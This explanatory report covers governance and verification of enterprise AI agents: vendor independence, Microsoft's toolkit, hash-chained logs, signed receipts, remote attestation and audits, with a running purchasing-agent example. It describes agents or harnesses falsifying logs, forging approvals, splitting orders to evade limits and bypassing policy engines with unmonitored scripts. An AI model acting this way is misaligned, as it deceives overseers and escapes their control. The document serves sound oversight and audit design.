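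The February figures come from Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) and the August figures from Gartner (2026). The June forecast starts at $65 million in 2024 and grows by 67.5% a year, which gives 65 × 1.675² ≈ $182 million for 2026. The highest figure for that year is 2.7 times the lowest. The February forecast has spending grow from $492 million to $1 billion in four years, or about 19% a year, whereas the August forecast has it rise by 68% in 2027 alone. Gartner may have counted different products each time, but the three forecasts do not fit a single growth curve.

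Wider totals are even less comparable. Gartner's August forecast puts the market for securing AI at $2.8 billion in 2026, but nearly half of that falls under "other". GlobalData's *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches* (2026) forecasts $45.4 billion by 2029 for all agentic AI, including the agents themselves. AI Era reports a Gartner prediction of more than $3 billion a year for guardian agents by 2030. That figure appears to be 6% of another firm's $52.6 billion forecast for the agent market, so an error in either number would affect it.

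Surveys of how many companies use agents differ just as widely. In a Gartner survey of 2,501 technology executives in mid-2025, 17% said their organisations had deployed agents. The Hacker News (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Team8, an investment firm, in which nearly 70% of enterprises already ran agents in production. The article uses "agent" for any system that can answer and act, which may explain part of the gap.

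Suppliers' own totals also need careful reading. Microsoft (2026) said in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. That number doesn't show how many of those agents a customer could use Agent 365 to stop.

### Prices and acquisitions

Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month, according to Enterprise DNA, a secondary source writing before the product launched in May. A company that bought it for 2,000 employees would pay $360,000 a year. The company would also need a Microsoft 365 E5 licence or an equivalent, according to Gartner's October report, partly reproduced in *Microsoft “leads” Gartner “AI Agent Management Platform” Magic Quadrant* (Quickenden, 2026). Agent 365 is an add-on for companies that already have that licence, but others may have to make a much larger purchase.

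Microsoft's open-source toolkit has no licence fee but still takes staff time. Rubinlake points out in its review of the toolkit that changing a rule means editing a file, running tests and deploying the new version, so compliance and legal staff depend on developers. If developers spent ten hours a month on such changes at EUR 100 an hour, maintenance alone would cost EUR 12,000 a year.

Larger companies have been buying specialists. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI and Check Point acquired Lakera, both of which sold security for AI systems. Cisco reportedly paid $400 million for Astrix, which manages the identities of software and agents (Claw Times). Gartner expects large security companies to continue buying startups. It also expects major suppliers to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, because these products often build on systems that customers already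 have.

An acquisition can give a startup more money and a wider range of features, but Gartner warns that consolidation may slow innovation and leave customers with products that no longer fit their needs. Suppose a company buys an independent control layer for the purchasing agent, and a year later the agent's platform supplier acquires the layer's maker. The software may be unchanged at first, but the platform supplier now owns it. The customer can prepare by keeping its rules in a portable language such as Cedar or Rego and negotiating a right to end the contract if the layer's maker is sold.

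### Four kinds of independence

Suppliers use "independent" in at least four senses:

- Ownership: the control and the agent's platform come from companies with different owners.
- Technology: the control runs on separate software and machines, so it can keep working when the platform fails.
- Data access: the control gets its evidence without relying on the platform to provide it.
- Income: the control's supplier doesn't depend on money from the company whose agents it judges.

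A product can have one kind of independence without the others. A startup may have no shareholders in common with a cloud company but make half its sales through that company's marketplace, which would give it a reason to avoid embarrassing the cloud company. Or its product may run as a plug-in inside the platform's gateway and stop whenever the gateway does.

Gartner has used "independent" in two ways. Its February guide advised companies to prioritise guardian agents that are independent of agent platforms, according to Cato Networks, a security company that stands to benefit from the advice. In October, Gartner defined agent management platforms as software that manages agents "independent of the execution environment". Microsoft's Agent 365 can satisfy the October definition by managing agents that run outside Microsoft's platform, but it is not independent in the February sense when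 it governs an agent that runs on that platform.

A company can also gain some independence by running a control itself. For example, the daily comparison of the agent's log with the purchasing system's records gives the company evidence from outside the agent's platform. It also avoids relying on an outside supplier that may have a financial reason to give a favourable verdict.

### The case for an independent layer

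According to AI Era, Gartner argues that a platform's safeguards work only within its own cloud, so no single provider can govern agents that work across several clouds. If the purchasing agent runs on AWS and asks an agent on Google Cloud to research a supplier, AWS can check calls that pass through its gateway, but it can't apply the customer's rules to what the other agent does next. Without a shared control layer, the customer has to write the rule about confidential prices twice and keep both versions consistent.

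This argument is weaker for finding agents than for controlling them, because platforms now also list agents from outside their own products. Microsoft imports lists of agents from other clouds, and it says it can discover 60 kinds of agent on employees' devices, including Claude Code and Codex. But Gartner cautions in its October report that agents built for Microsoft's platform, or connected to it through its developer kit, receive richer controls, and that other agents need further integration. A customer may therefore find the AWS agent in Microsoft's registry but be unable to block its orders from there.

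The other argument, which Fiddler makes, is that a supplier can't govern its own agents impartially, let alone a competitor's. A platform company earns more when customers give its agents more work, and reports of frequent failures could discourage customers from doing so. The company also chooses the default settings and decides what its dashboard counts as a success. If the purchasing agent buys overpriced monitors, the dashboard could count the order as a success because the tool call worked.

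Fiddler doesn't cite a case in which a platform hid or excused its agents' failures. Microsoft publishes a long list of things its own toolkit fails to detect, which is some evidence on the other side. Independent suppliers have an interest too, because they sell more when customers distrust the controls that come with a platform. The argument gives customers a good reason to want outside tests, but it doesn't show that an independent product will judge an agent more accurately.

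Forrester argues on more technical grounds that monitoring and intervention must sit outside the agent's work cycle so that they remain available when the agent or its platform behaves unpredictably. Its examples are Airbnb, where separate guardrails stop experiments when key measurements drift too far, and JPMorgan, where a risk function checks AI models independently of the teams that build them.

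Both of Forrester's examples support separating a control from what it controls. But Airbnb runs its own guardrails and JPMorgan employs its own reviewers, so neither company needed an outside supplier to do this. A platform company could also run its controls on separate machines under a separate team. The examples therefore support independent technology and a division of responsibility, but they offer little evidence about who should own the control.

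### The platforms' reply

Platform suppliers can answer that their controls can use more information. Agent 365 connects to Microsoft's systems for identity, device management, data protection and threat detection. If an employee's laptop shows signs of infection, Microsoft can take that into account when the purchasing agent asks for access on her behalf. An independent layer that receives only the tool call would lack that information. Gartner lists this integration among the product's strengths, although it helps only customers who have deployed the other Microsoft products.

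Platforms can also act before an agent makes a tool call. Microsoft evaluates an agent's identity and context before granting access, and AWS's gateway can remove a forbidden tool from the list before the model proposes a call. A separate product that receives a call only when the agent makes it has fewer chances to intervene.

A further point in the platforms' favour is that every added part can fail. Suppose the platform and the independent layer are each available 99.9% of the time, and their failures are unrelated. If the layer fails closed, the agent can work only when both are running:

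0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998

Expected downtime rises from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5. If the layer fails open, the agent keeps working during those extra hours, but without the layer's checks.

The same integration can make a single failure more serious. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account on the platform might be able to change the agent, loosen its rules and turn off its alerts. With a separate control layer run by its own administrators, the attacker would have to break into a second system. This benefit disappears if staff sign in to both with the same account.

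So the platforms' reply is strongest for a company whose agents all run on one platform. That company loses little coverage by using the platform's own controls, and it benefits every day from the extra information and simpler operation. A company with agents on five platforms gains more from a shared layer, provided the layer can block calls on each of them.

### An independent layer that relies on the platform

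Many independent products still depend on the platforms they supervise. *Arcjet launches runtime security to track and control AI agents in production* (Riley, 2026) describes one such product, which the security startup Arcjet launched in September. Customers can send it records of agent activity through OpenTelemetry, a common set of tools for collecting data about running software. Those who use Claude can also send records through Anthropic's Compliance API. Arcjet joins the records from separate sessions into one history for each agent.

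If the customer connected the purchasing agent to Arcjet, an order for monitors would be handled as follows:

1. The agent proposes the order.
2. The application sends the details to Arcjet before running the tool.
3. Arcjet compares them with the customer's rules and returns a decision.
4. The application stops the call, asks a person or lets the order run.
5. After the call, Arcjet checks the result before the work continues.

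Arcjet supplies the policy engine, but the enforcement point is in the application. If a developer forgets to add the check to one tool, or the application ignores a refusal, the order goes through.

Arcjet is owned independently of Anthropic and makes its decisions with separate software, some of which runs inside the customer's program. But it depends on Anthropic for the data it gets through the Compliance API. If Anthropic left a type of action out of that API, a customer who relied on it would have a gap in Arcjet's history and might not notice.

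Each side's arguments hold only in part for this kind of product. The customer still gets one set of rules for several platforms, which is most of the benefit of wider reach. The platform no longer judges its own agents, but it still supplies part of the evidence, so the concern about its interests remains. The platform also still has more information, because Arcjet receives only what the platform chooses to share through its interface. But if the platform offers a hook before each tool call, an outside product can act there as early as a native one.

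A customer can reduce this dependence by controlling the place where an action takes effect. For example, if a purchasing system accepts orders only from an independent gateway, the gateway can reject an order without the agent platform's cooperation, but it can't prevent harm inside the platform.

Platforms could also share more data. Microsoft (2026) launched an AI Transparency Initiative in November with more than 40 organisations, including Mastercard and Volvo Cars. Microsoft acknowledged that existing controls can't independently verify a model's account of its own behaviour, and it promised evidence that customers could use in other suppliers' security tools. If Microsoft delivers this, independent products will have more data, but that data will still come from Microsoft.

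### What open source settles

Anyone can read the code of an open-source control, look for mistakes and change it. According to Rubinlake, outside testers read the code of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and published 15 ways to bypass it. Customers of a closed product would have to wait for its supplier to find and disclose such weaknesses, or pay someone to test it without access to the code.

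Reading the public code doesn't establish what a particular company is running, because a hosting provider may use an older version, change a few lines or load no rules. Microsoft publishes signed build records that can link a downloaded package to its source code, but these records can't show which program a hosted service runs or how its operator has configured it. Showing that requires other evidence, such as remote attestation, in which hardware or a cloud platform signs a statement about the running program.

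Open code also doesn't guarantee independence from platform suppliers. IBM owns Red Hat, which started asago, and the project matches policies to risks using IBM's AI Risk Atlas. Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, also support the project. A company that disagrees with IBM's list of risks can change its own copy of the software, which it couldn't do with a closed product. But it then has to maintain that copy, and most companies will probably accept the version the project publishes.

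For that reason, it matters who decides what goes into the published version. Some companies transfer open-source projects to a foundation, a non-profit body that can hold the project's name and set rules for accepting changes. This makes it harder for one company to steer the project towards its own products or abandon it, although the original company's employees may still do most of the work.

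### What became of Microsoft's plan for a foundation

When Microsoft released its toolkit in April, it wrote that agent governance was too important for any single supplier to control. Microsoft said it was talking to foundation leaders and people in OWASP's agent security community and hoped to move the project to a foundation, but it gave no date.

Rubinlake, a consultancy, reported that the move hadn't happened by September. It also found that one person had contributed most of the work and that the project had 265 open issues. Open issues include feature requests as well as faults, so the number doesn't measure quality. Dependence on one person is the more serious problem, because security fixes may slow if that person leaves.

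Imran Siddique, the toolkit's creator, has since moved to OPAQUE, a company that specialises in protected computing environments. In August, OPAQUE contributed a different project, TRACE, to the Linux Foundation, a neutral non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. The contribution came within about ten weeks of TRACE's introduction in June. TRACE is a specification for signed evidence about what AI agents and other software ran, and OPAQUE developed it with Microsoft, AMD, Intel and a research institute. Siddique, speaking as OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that the supplier that produces such evidence must not control it (Linux Foundation, 2026).

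The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that hosts the Model Context Protocol, also did not include Microsoft's toolkit in its *Projects* list at the end of October. The foundation had just accepted four more projects, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*). Microsoft had named other possible partners in April, so the toolkit could still move elsewhere.

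A company that wants a control under a foundation's stewardship can already use agentgateway or Agent Router, two open-source gateways hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation that connect agents to models and tools. They don't replace all of Microsoft's toolkit, which also covers identity and emergency stops. Companies that prefer the toolkit can keep using and changing their copies under its MIT licence even if Microsoft stops maintaining it, but they would then have to find and fix its security flaws themselves.

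## Proving that a control ran

If a developer adds Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit to the purchasing agent but forgets to load the files that contain the rules, the agent still starts normally and the toolkit's dashboard displays the status "governed". But the toolkit allows every action by default, so it won't stop an order to any supplier at any price. It refuses actions when its engine fails, but it doesn't treat an empty set of rules as a failure. Microsoft describes this risk in its May 2026 documentation and credits Periculo, the outside security tester, with finding it.

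Microsoft suggests several remedies. In strict mode, an agent without rules can't do anything, so the developer soon notices that they are missing. The command `agt audit` checks which rules are loaded and looks for permissive defaults, and `agt doctor` checks that the toolkit's components have started properly. Microsoft was also building a start-up warning and a dashboard indicator that shows whether rules are in force, not just whether a developer has imported the software. A company can add its own test by having the agent propose an order to a fictitious supplier each time it starts and checking that the toolkit blocks it.

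### Five claims about a control

A vendor that calls an agent "governed" could be making any of five claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How the purchasing agent could still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The toolkit is part of the agent's program | Nobody loaded the rules, so an order goes to an unapproved supplier |
| It is switched on with the stated rules | A list of the loaded rules and a refused test order | A script places an order by a route that bypasses the control |
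| It ran on this action | A signed record of the decision about this order | The next order takes a route that bypasses the control |
| It covered every action | A matching decision for every order in the purchasing system | An order satisfies every rule but costs too much |
| It prevents harm | Tests and real results that compare losses with and without the control | An attack succeeds that the tests didn't include |

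Proof that a control ran on every order doesn't establish that it prevents harm. The order for overpriced monitors satisfied every rule, so the company would have lost EUR 600 even if the toolkit had been installed, loaded with the right rules and applied to every order that year, and all the records were genuine.

### What a chained log can detect

A policy engine can sign its record of each decision with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that record. Signing records one by one doesn't reveal that someone has deleted one of them, so many designs also link the records in a chain:

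*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, record *i*)

*H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code. Each code *h*ᵢ depends on the current record and the previous code, and therefore on every earlier record.

A toy hash function is enough to show how this works. Multiply the previous code by 31, add the amount of the order in euros, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. Starting from 0, three orders give these codes:

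| Record | Amount | Original code | Code after someone changes record 2 to EUR 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EUR 4,800 | 812 | 812 |
| 2 | EUR 3,000 | 256 | 547 |
| 3 | EUR 1,200 | 163 | 211 |

Suppose the company gives an auditor the final code, 163, on Friday, and someone edits record 2 over the weekend. On Monday, the auditor recalculates the chain, gets 211 and knows that the log has changed. With the toy function, many different logs produce 163, so someone could easily change the log without changing the final code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second log with the same code.

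Suppose the agent also runs a script that places an order for EUR 9,000 without going through the policy engine. The log still has three records, and the final code is still 163. The auditor's check succeeds because nobody has changed the records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

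*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades log protection on four levels, from weakest to strongest: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Even a signed log can be missing the EUR 9,000 order.

### Logs that verify but are wrong

The program that writes the log may record something false. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to aider, a harness for coding agents, and made aider falsify its own log while it worked. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs because aider calculated the hashes from the false records.

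Logs can also lose content when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends several at once, it rejects the message and records neither the message nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one involving a rejected argument, affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one of the models. Overall, only 33 of the 365 unaltered records that the researchers checked were misleading, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

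In tests by Dai and colleagues, comparing the log with a second one kept outside the harness exposed alterations far more reliably than having an AI examine the log alone. When the researchers made small changes to copies of 115 logs, one AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The agents were doing small coding tasks and the researchers made the alterations themselves, so the exact rates may not hold for a purchasing agent.

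*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a second record is necessary under certain assumptions. For example, the purchasing agent might place three approved orders in March, or it might place the same three plus an unapproved fourth that it leaves out of its log. The log would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same conclusion about both. Either answer about whether every order was approved would be wrong in one case, so the auditor can soundly conclude only that the log doesn't settle the question.

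A claim that a control covered every action is easier to refute than to support. If the purchasing system contains one order from the agent and the complete approval log has no approval for it, the claim is false, whatever other records are missing. If the company has lost the approval log for that hour, the auditor can't tell whether the order was approved, and Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the loss separately instead of calling it a violation. To support the claim, the auditor has to match every order to an approval and show that nobody could have created an order outside the purchasing system. The researchers illustrate the method with invented records and haven't tested it on working agents.

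The same reasoning applies to human approval. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent logs that a user used the chat window to confirm an email to an outside address, but the server that issues approvals has no record of one. The log entry shows only that the agent's software registered a confirmation, and a faulty or manipulated agent could write such an entry without asking anybody.

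### Who signs and who keeps a copy

An administrator who holds the signing key and the only copy of the log can change record 2 to EUR 300, recalculate the codes and sign everything again. The new log ends in 211 and is internally consistent. Only someone who has kept the number 163 can tell that it isn't the original.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, therefore lets operators store the latest code outside the system, on a medium that nobody can overwrite. It acknowledges that a complete rewrite by a privileged user can be detected only by comparing the log with such a copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly warns that a log kept inside the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator. If the company sends the code to its auditor once a week, an administrator can still rewrite up to a week of records before the next copy is sent.

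The choice of signer determines who could forge a record:

| Holder of the signing key | Who can't forge a record alone | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or its harness | Outsiders without the key | A manipulated agent can sign a false record |
| A gateway that the customer runs | The agent | The customer's administrators can sign a false record |
| The service that receives the call | The agent and the customer | Services that don't take part leave no receipt |

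In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) argues that the service receiving an agent's call should sign for it, because that service observes the call directly and doesn't belong to the agent's operator. In his protocol, Sello, the service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. For example, a supplier's mail server could sign a receipt for the email in which the purchasing agent accepted an 8% price increase. The company would then have proof of the email even if its own harness had lost the record.

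Figuera acknowledges three weaknesses. An agent that avoids participating services produces no receipts, a service may collude with the agent's operator, and services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The purchasing system is a more practical place to start, because the company controls it and can require it to sign. But this gives up some of the protection, since an outsider would again have to trust the company.

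### Receipts that an outsider can replay

A signed record can also show whether a decision followed from the rules. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a framework that does this with "governance receipts". AgentBound checks each action against three authorities: the agent's permissions, a set of rules signed by the agent's owner, and the receiving service's description of what the action does, including whether anyone can reverse it. It then applies the strictest of the three results.

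If the purchasing agent wanted to place an order for EUR 7,000, AgentBound would work as follows:

1. The agent's permissions allow the order, but the owner's rules require a review, so the result is "review", with human approval as a condition.
2. AgentBound writes a receipt with the order, the exact versions of the permissions, rules and service description, each authority's answer and the result.
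3. The agent signs the receipt.
4. AgentBound adds its own signature, which covers both the receipt and the agent's signature.
5. An append-only ledger stores the receipt.
6. An auditor later checks the signatures, fetches the versions that the receipt names and repeats the decision.

The version numbers would show if the company had applied last month's rules by mistake. If the engine had allowed an order that the rules prohibited, the auditor would get a different answer when repeating the check.

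An auditor checks an AgentBound receipt by repeating the decision with the facts recorded in it. If the engine used an outdated list and recorded an unapproved supplier as approved, repeating the decision confirms the wrong result. AgentBound also creates the receipt before the action runs, so it doesn't show whether an order went through.

AgentBound can provide good evidence that the control ran on a particular order, but Kaul and colleagues assume that it covered every order. An agent that can act without passing through the engine falls outside their design. They also assume that nobody has compromised the engine or its keys. They have designed a benchmark for the framework but have not yet published results.

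### How remote attestation works

A valid signature doesn't show which program produced the receipt. An operator could delete the rule about approved suppliers, keep the key and go on signing receipts. Remote attestation is meant to solve this problem by having the hardware or cloud platform, rather than the operator, identify the running program.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied the method to people who use somebody else's agent online and have only the developer's word that it runs a guardrail. The procedure has six steps:

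1. The developer packs an open-source guardrail into a wrapper program and loads it into an enclave, a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else.
2. The platform calculates the program's measurement, a hash that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The developer loads the private agent into the enclave. Its inputs, tool calls and outputs now pass through the wrapper.
4. A user sends a question, *x*, and the agent produces a response, *r*. The wrapper calculates *d* = *H*(*x*, *r*).
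5. The platform signs a document that contains the measurement and *d*.
6. The user checks the platform's signature, compares the measurement with one calculated from the public code, and calculates *d* again from the question and the response.

Each check rules out a different kind of cheating. A wrong signature means the document didn't come from the platform or someone has altered it. A wrong measurement means a different program ran. A wrong value of *d* means the document belongs to another exchange. The user can make these checks without seeing the developer's agent, which may contain trade secrets.

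### What the experiment found

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it in an enclave on AWS. They then tampered with it in three ways:

| Change | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| A byte of the signed document | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Hash of question and response | 100 of 100 |

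These results show that the checks work as designed against changes to the things they cover. The results don't measure how hard it would be to break into the enclave or trick the guardrail.

Running in the enclave made the guardrail checks and the agent's responses take 25% to 38% longer. A typical response to one set of questions took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. The enclave needs a larger machine because the whole guardrail system has to fit in the enclave's memory. That machine cost USD 0.192 an hour, compared with USD 0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent. Over a month of continuous use, that comes to about USD 140 instead of USD 8, which many companies could easily afford for an agent that spends their money.

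The guardrail itself, Llama Guard 3, was much less impressive, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54 on unsafe content. For every 100 unsafe items, it would catch 54, miss 46, and raise about 38 false alarms. Each of the 46 misses could come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

The experiment's proofs are also limited in two other ways. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through an outside company's interface, so the measurement covers the code that made the request but not the model that answered it. In the version for chat services, the signed hash covers only the response, so a user could prove that the agent wrote "Yes, you can cancel without a penalty" but not which contract the question was about.

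Remote attestation wouldn't automatically prevent the false "governed" status either. If a company ran Microsoft's toolkit in an enclave and loaded the rule files after the platform measured the code, the measurement would match the public code whether the company had loaded forty rules or none. To show which rules were loaded, the company would have to include them in the measured program or put their hash in the signed document.

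### Objections to attestation

Users of the AWS system still have to trust AWS, which calculates the measurement and protects the signing key. Jin and colleagues argue that the method adds no new party to trust, because a developer who hosts an agent on AWS already relies on AWS. That is a good argument for the developer, but the agent's users may not have chosen AWS themselves.

Another possible answer is to spread the trust over several companies. *AI Identity* describes CrossGuard, a system in which protected environments on Intel and AMD chips verify each other without a shared authority. This makes it easier to combine evidence from different makers, but the user still has to trust each maker for the part that runs on its chips.

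Another objection is that the guardrail has to be public, because users need it to calculate the expected measurement. A dishonest developer can then test harmful responses against a copy until one gets through. Jin and colleagues suggest that users insist on guardrails that the community regards as best practice, and expect research, shared benchmarks and simulated attacks to inform that judgement. The objection is weaker for written rules. A supplier gains little from knowing that orders above EUR 5,000 need approval, although an agent could use that knowledge to split an order. A company may still want to keep its rules private for commercial reasons, for example if they include a list of approved suppliers.

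The most serious objection is that the platform attests only to the program it measures. The developer could run a second copy of the agent on an ordinary machine, without any guardrail, and request proofs only from the copy in the enclave. The agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper and run its own commands inside the enclave. To reduce the second risk, Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only instructions that can't run as code.

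The receiving system can block the unguarded copy's actions by requiring proof that the control ran. If the purchasing system accepts an order only with a valid attestation that covers that order, the unguarded copy can still propose orders but can't place them. This makes the purchasing system the enforcement point. It doesn't help with outside recipients that accept messages from anyone, such as a supplier's mail server.

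### When one company supplies everything

If AWS hosted the purchasing agent, ran the gateway that checked its orders and signed the gateway's attestation, the gateway would be a vendor-run control, meaning that the customer sees its results but can't inspect how it works. The attestation would still have some value, because the measurement would change if an AWS engineer altered the gateway's code by mistake or an intruder altered it without access to the signing system.

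A signed measurement of the gateway's code would not protect the customer against AWS itself, because AWS controls both the program and the signing key and could sign a false measurement. Customers have a reason to trust AWS not to do this, since it would risk its reputation and contracts, but that reason doesn't come from the cryptography. If the gateway's code is secret, the customer also has no expected measurement to compare with the signed one. It can check that the same program ran today as last month, but not what that program does.

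The customer could ask an outside reviewer to inspect the code and publish the correct measurement. It could also get the control and the attestation from different companies. Microsoft's toolkit plugs into Microsoft's own Agent Framework, so one company may supply both the control and the software for building the agent. But according to Microsoft, the toolkit's core packages don't depend on its cloud, so a customer can run them on another provider's machines and get the attestation there. Comparing the log with the purchasing system's own records helps no matter who signed the other evidence.

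### Attesting to every decision

Newer research tries to prove more than the presence of a guardrail. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a system for regulators to monitor an agent before its release without seeing the model's secret parameters. A planning model reads the user's request before any untrusted material arrives. It writes a manifest of the expected tool calls in order, the operating-system functions they need and the laws that apply. A monitor then compares each call with the manifest and adds every action and decision to a hash chain. All of this runs in protected hardware, which signs the chain's final hash, so a regulator can check the whole run with one attestation.

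In tests with three models, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every one that matched it. The attestation and record-keeping added less than 1% to the running time, on top of the overhead of using protected hardware. A language model judged compliance with privacy law less reliably. It blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the tested models but only 81.8% of those by the third, and wrongly blocked between 4% and 10% of the lawful ones. The hardware would sign the language model's decisions whether or not they were correct.

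The tools in these tests returned placeholder answers, so the results are weak evidence about work with real systems. The strict plan would also work poorly for the purchasing agent, because the monitor checks each call's arguments as well as the tool's name, and nobody can know the right supplier and price until the agent has compared the quotes.

Duddu and colleagues also concede that the hardware signs the system's starting state but doesn't directly confirm that the filters on operating-system functions were installed for a particular request. In one test, the monitor alone stopped only 74% of the forbidden system calls, and the filters caught the rest. The design requires trust in the chip makers instead of the machine's operator, and its security claims don't cover attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. Researchers have recently extracted secrets from such hardware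 by attaching equipment to its memory.

### Proofs that keep the rules private

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the purchasing agent could prove that an order fits within the department's remaining budget without revealing the budget. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes proofs that tie a particular agent and request to the policy they satisfy. It offers a proof of concept and presents the general claim as a hypothesis for others to test.

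These proofs don't require the rules to be public, but they have limits. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that a certificate proves only the formal statement produced from a policy, not that the policy was wise or that the software translated it correctly. A proof can also rely on incorrect facts. If the accounting system says that EUR 80,000 remains when the true figure is EUR 8,000, the agent can produce a valid proof that a EUR 50,000 order is within budget.

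*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) makes this assumption explicit, since its proofs take as given the value the system committed to. It also ties each proof to an attestation of the program that produced it, so nobody can replace one without the other. This makes it harder to pass off a proof from an unapproved program, but it can't correct the budget figure.

### Products that offer evidence

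Companies already sell simpler forms of proof. According to Figuera, who has a competing protocol, Attested Intelligence supplies a proxy that signs a receipt for every MCP tool call and links the receipts in a chain. Customers can check the receipts offline. The signing component runs within the operator's own systems and doesn't need protected hardware. The operator can therefore show an auditor that nobody without the key has altered the receipts, but the auditor has to trust the operator about which program signed them and whether every call passed through the proxy.

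Pipelock, another product in Figuera's survey, signs records in a separate process from the agent, which makes it harder for a manipulated agent to forge them. As of May 2026, signatures from an independent witness were planned but not yet available. Figuera compares the products' designs but doesn't report how they performed in use.

Other suppliers promote the same goal in broader terms. In an interview for *AI governance shifts toward provable control* (Nashawaty, 2026), Sudeep Goswami, chief executive of the gateway company Traefik Labs, says that an agent's credentials can't show whether it should take a specific action in the current circumstances. A buyer could ask such a supplier for the evidence behind one order: the rules in force, the decision, and who signed the record. The buyer could also ask for a way to find orders that have no record.

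## Audits, certification and legal duties

A buyer who asks for the evidence behind one order may instead receive an auditor's report or a certificate. It can save the buyer a lot of work, but its value depends on what the auditor did. The auditor may have read the supplier's policies, checked a sample of last year's records, or tested the product by attacking it.

### Four kinds of review

An audit of procedures checks whether an organisation has suitable policies and follows them. An audit of a control checks whether one safeguard, such as a manager's approval, worked throughout a given period. A product test examines how one version of a product behaves when testers try to make it fail, and an incident investigation examines what went wrong in a single case.

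| Review | Who usually pays | Access | What the reviewers sample | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of procedures | The organisation under audit | Policies, staff and records of decisions | Some departments and documents | Usually a certificate and its scope |
| Audit of a control over a period | The organisation under audit | Settings and records | Some of the occasions when the control should have worked | A report that customers usually receive in confidence |
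| Product test | The supplier, a customer or the testers themselves | Anything from the public product to its source code | Attacks and tasks that the testers choose | Everything, a summary or nothing |
| Incident investigation | The organisation involved or a public authority | Logs, staff and affected systems | Records from around the incident | Anything from a full report to nothing |

Even a published report may leave things out. For example, OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack before METR published them.

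Sampling can also hide failures. Suppose 100 of the purchasing agent's orders in a year exceeded EUR 5,000, and four of them went through without approval. An auditor who checks 25 of the 100 at random will miss all four with a probability of

(75 × 74 × 73 × 72)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.31

The auditor also has to draw the sample from the purchasing system, which gives a 69% chance of finding at least one unapproved order. A sample from the log of approvals would contain none, because every order in that log has an approval.

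### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses the controls of a service provider, such as a company that hosts a gateway. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Fini, which sells customer-service agents, describes only Type 2 in its guide for buyers, so a buyer should check which type a supplier is offering.

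Suppose the company that hosts the purchasing agent's gateway has a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The report might show a buyer that only authorised engineers changed the gateway's code between January and June. It would cover whether the gateway blocks orders to unapproved suppliers only if the company had listed that as one of its controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors of AI applications to check whether a SOC 2 report's scope included risks specific to AI, and to look for records of simulated attacks by independent specialists.

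ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its use of AI. Certification bodies audit the organisation and return for surveillance audits. UL sells such audits. Under its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026), it assesses the management system and the AI systems within its scope, but certifies only the management system. The terms rule out certification of a separate product or application, and any safety certification.

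If the purchasing agent's supplier held this certificate, the buyer would have evidence that the supplier has a procedure for assessing changes to its agents. This is useful because a new tool or model can invalidate an earlier approval. The certificate wouldn't show that the supplier tested last month's change properly or that the agent stays within its spending limit.

### How a company obtains an AIUC-1 certificate

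AIUC-1 is a private standard for individual AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first firm that AIUC accredited to perform the audits, describes the process:

1. The company decides which agents to put forward.
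2. AIUC helps it collect evidence and find gaps.
3. AIUC helps it close the gaps, for example by changing policies or technical safeguards.
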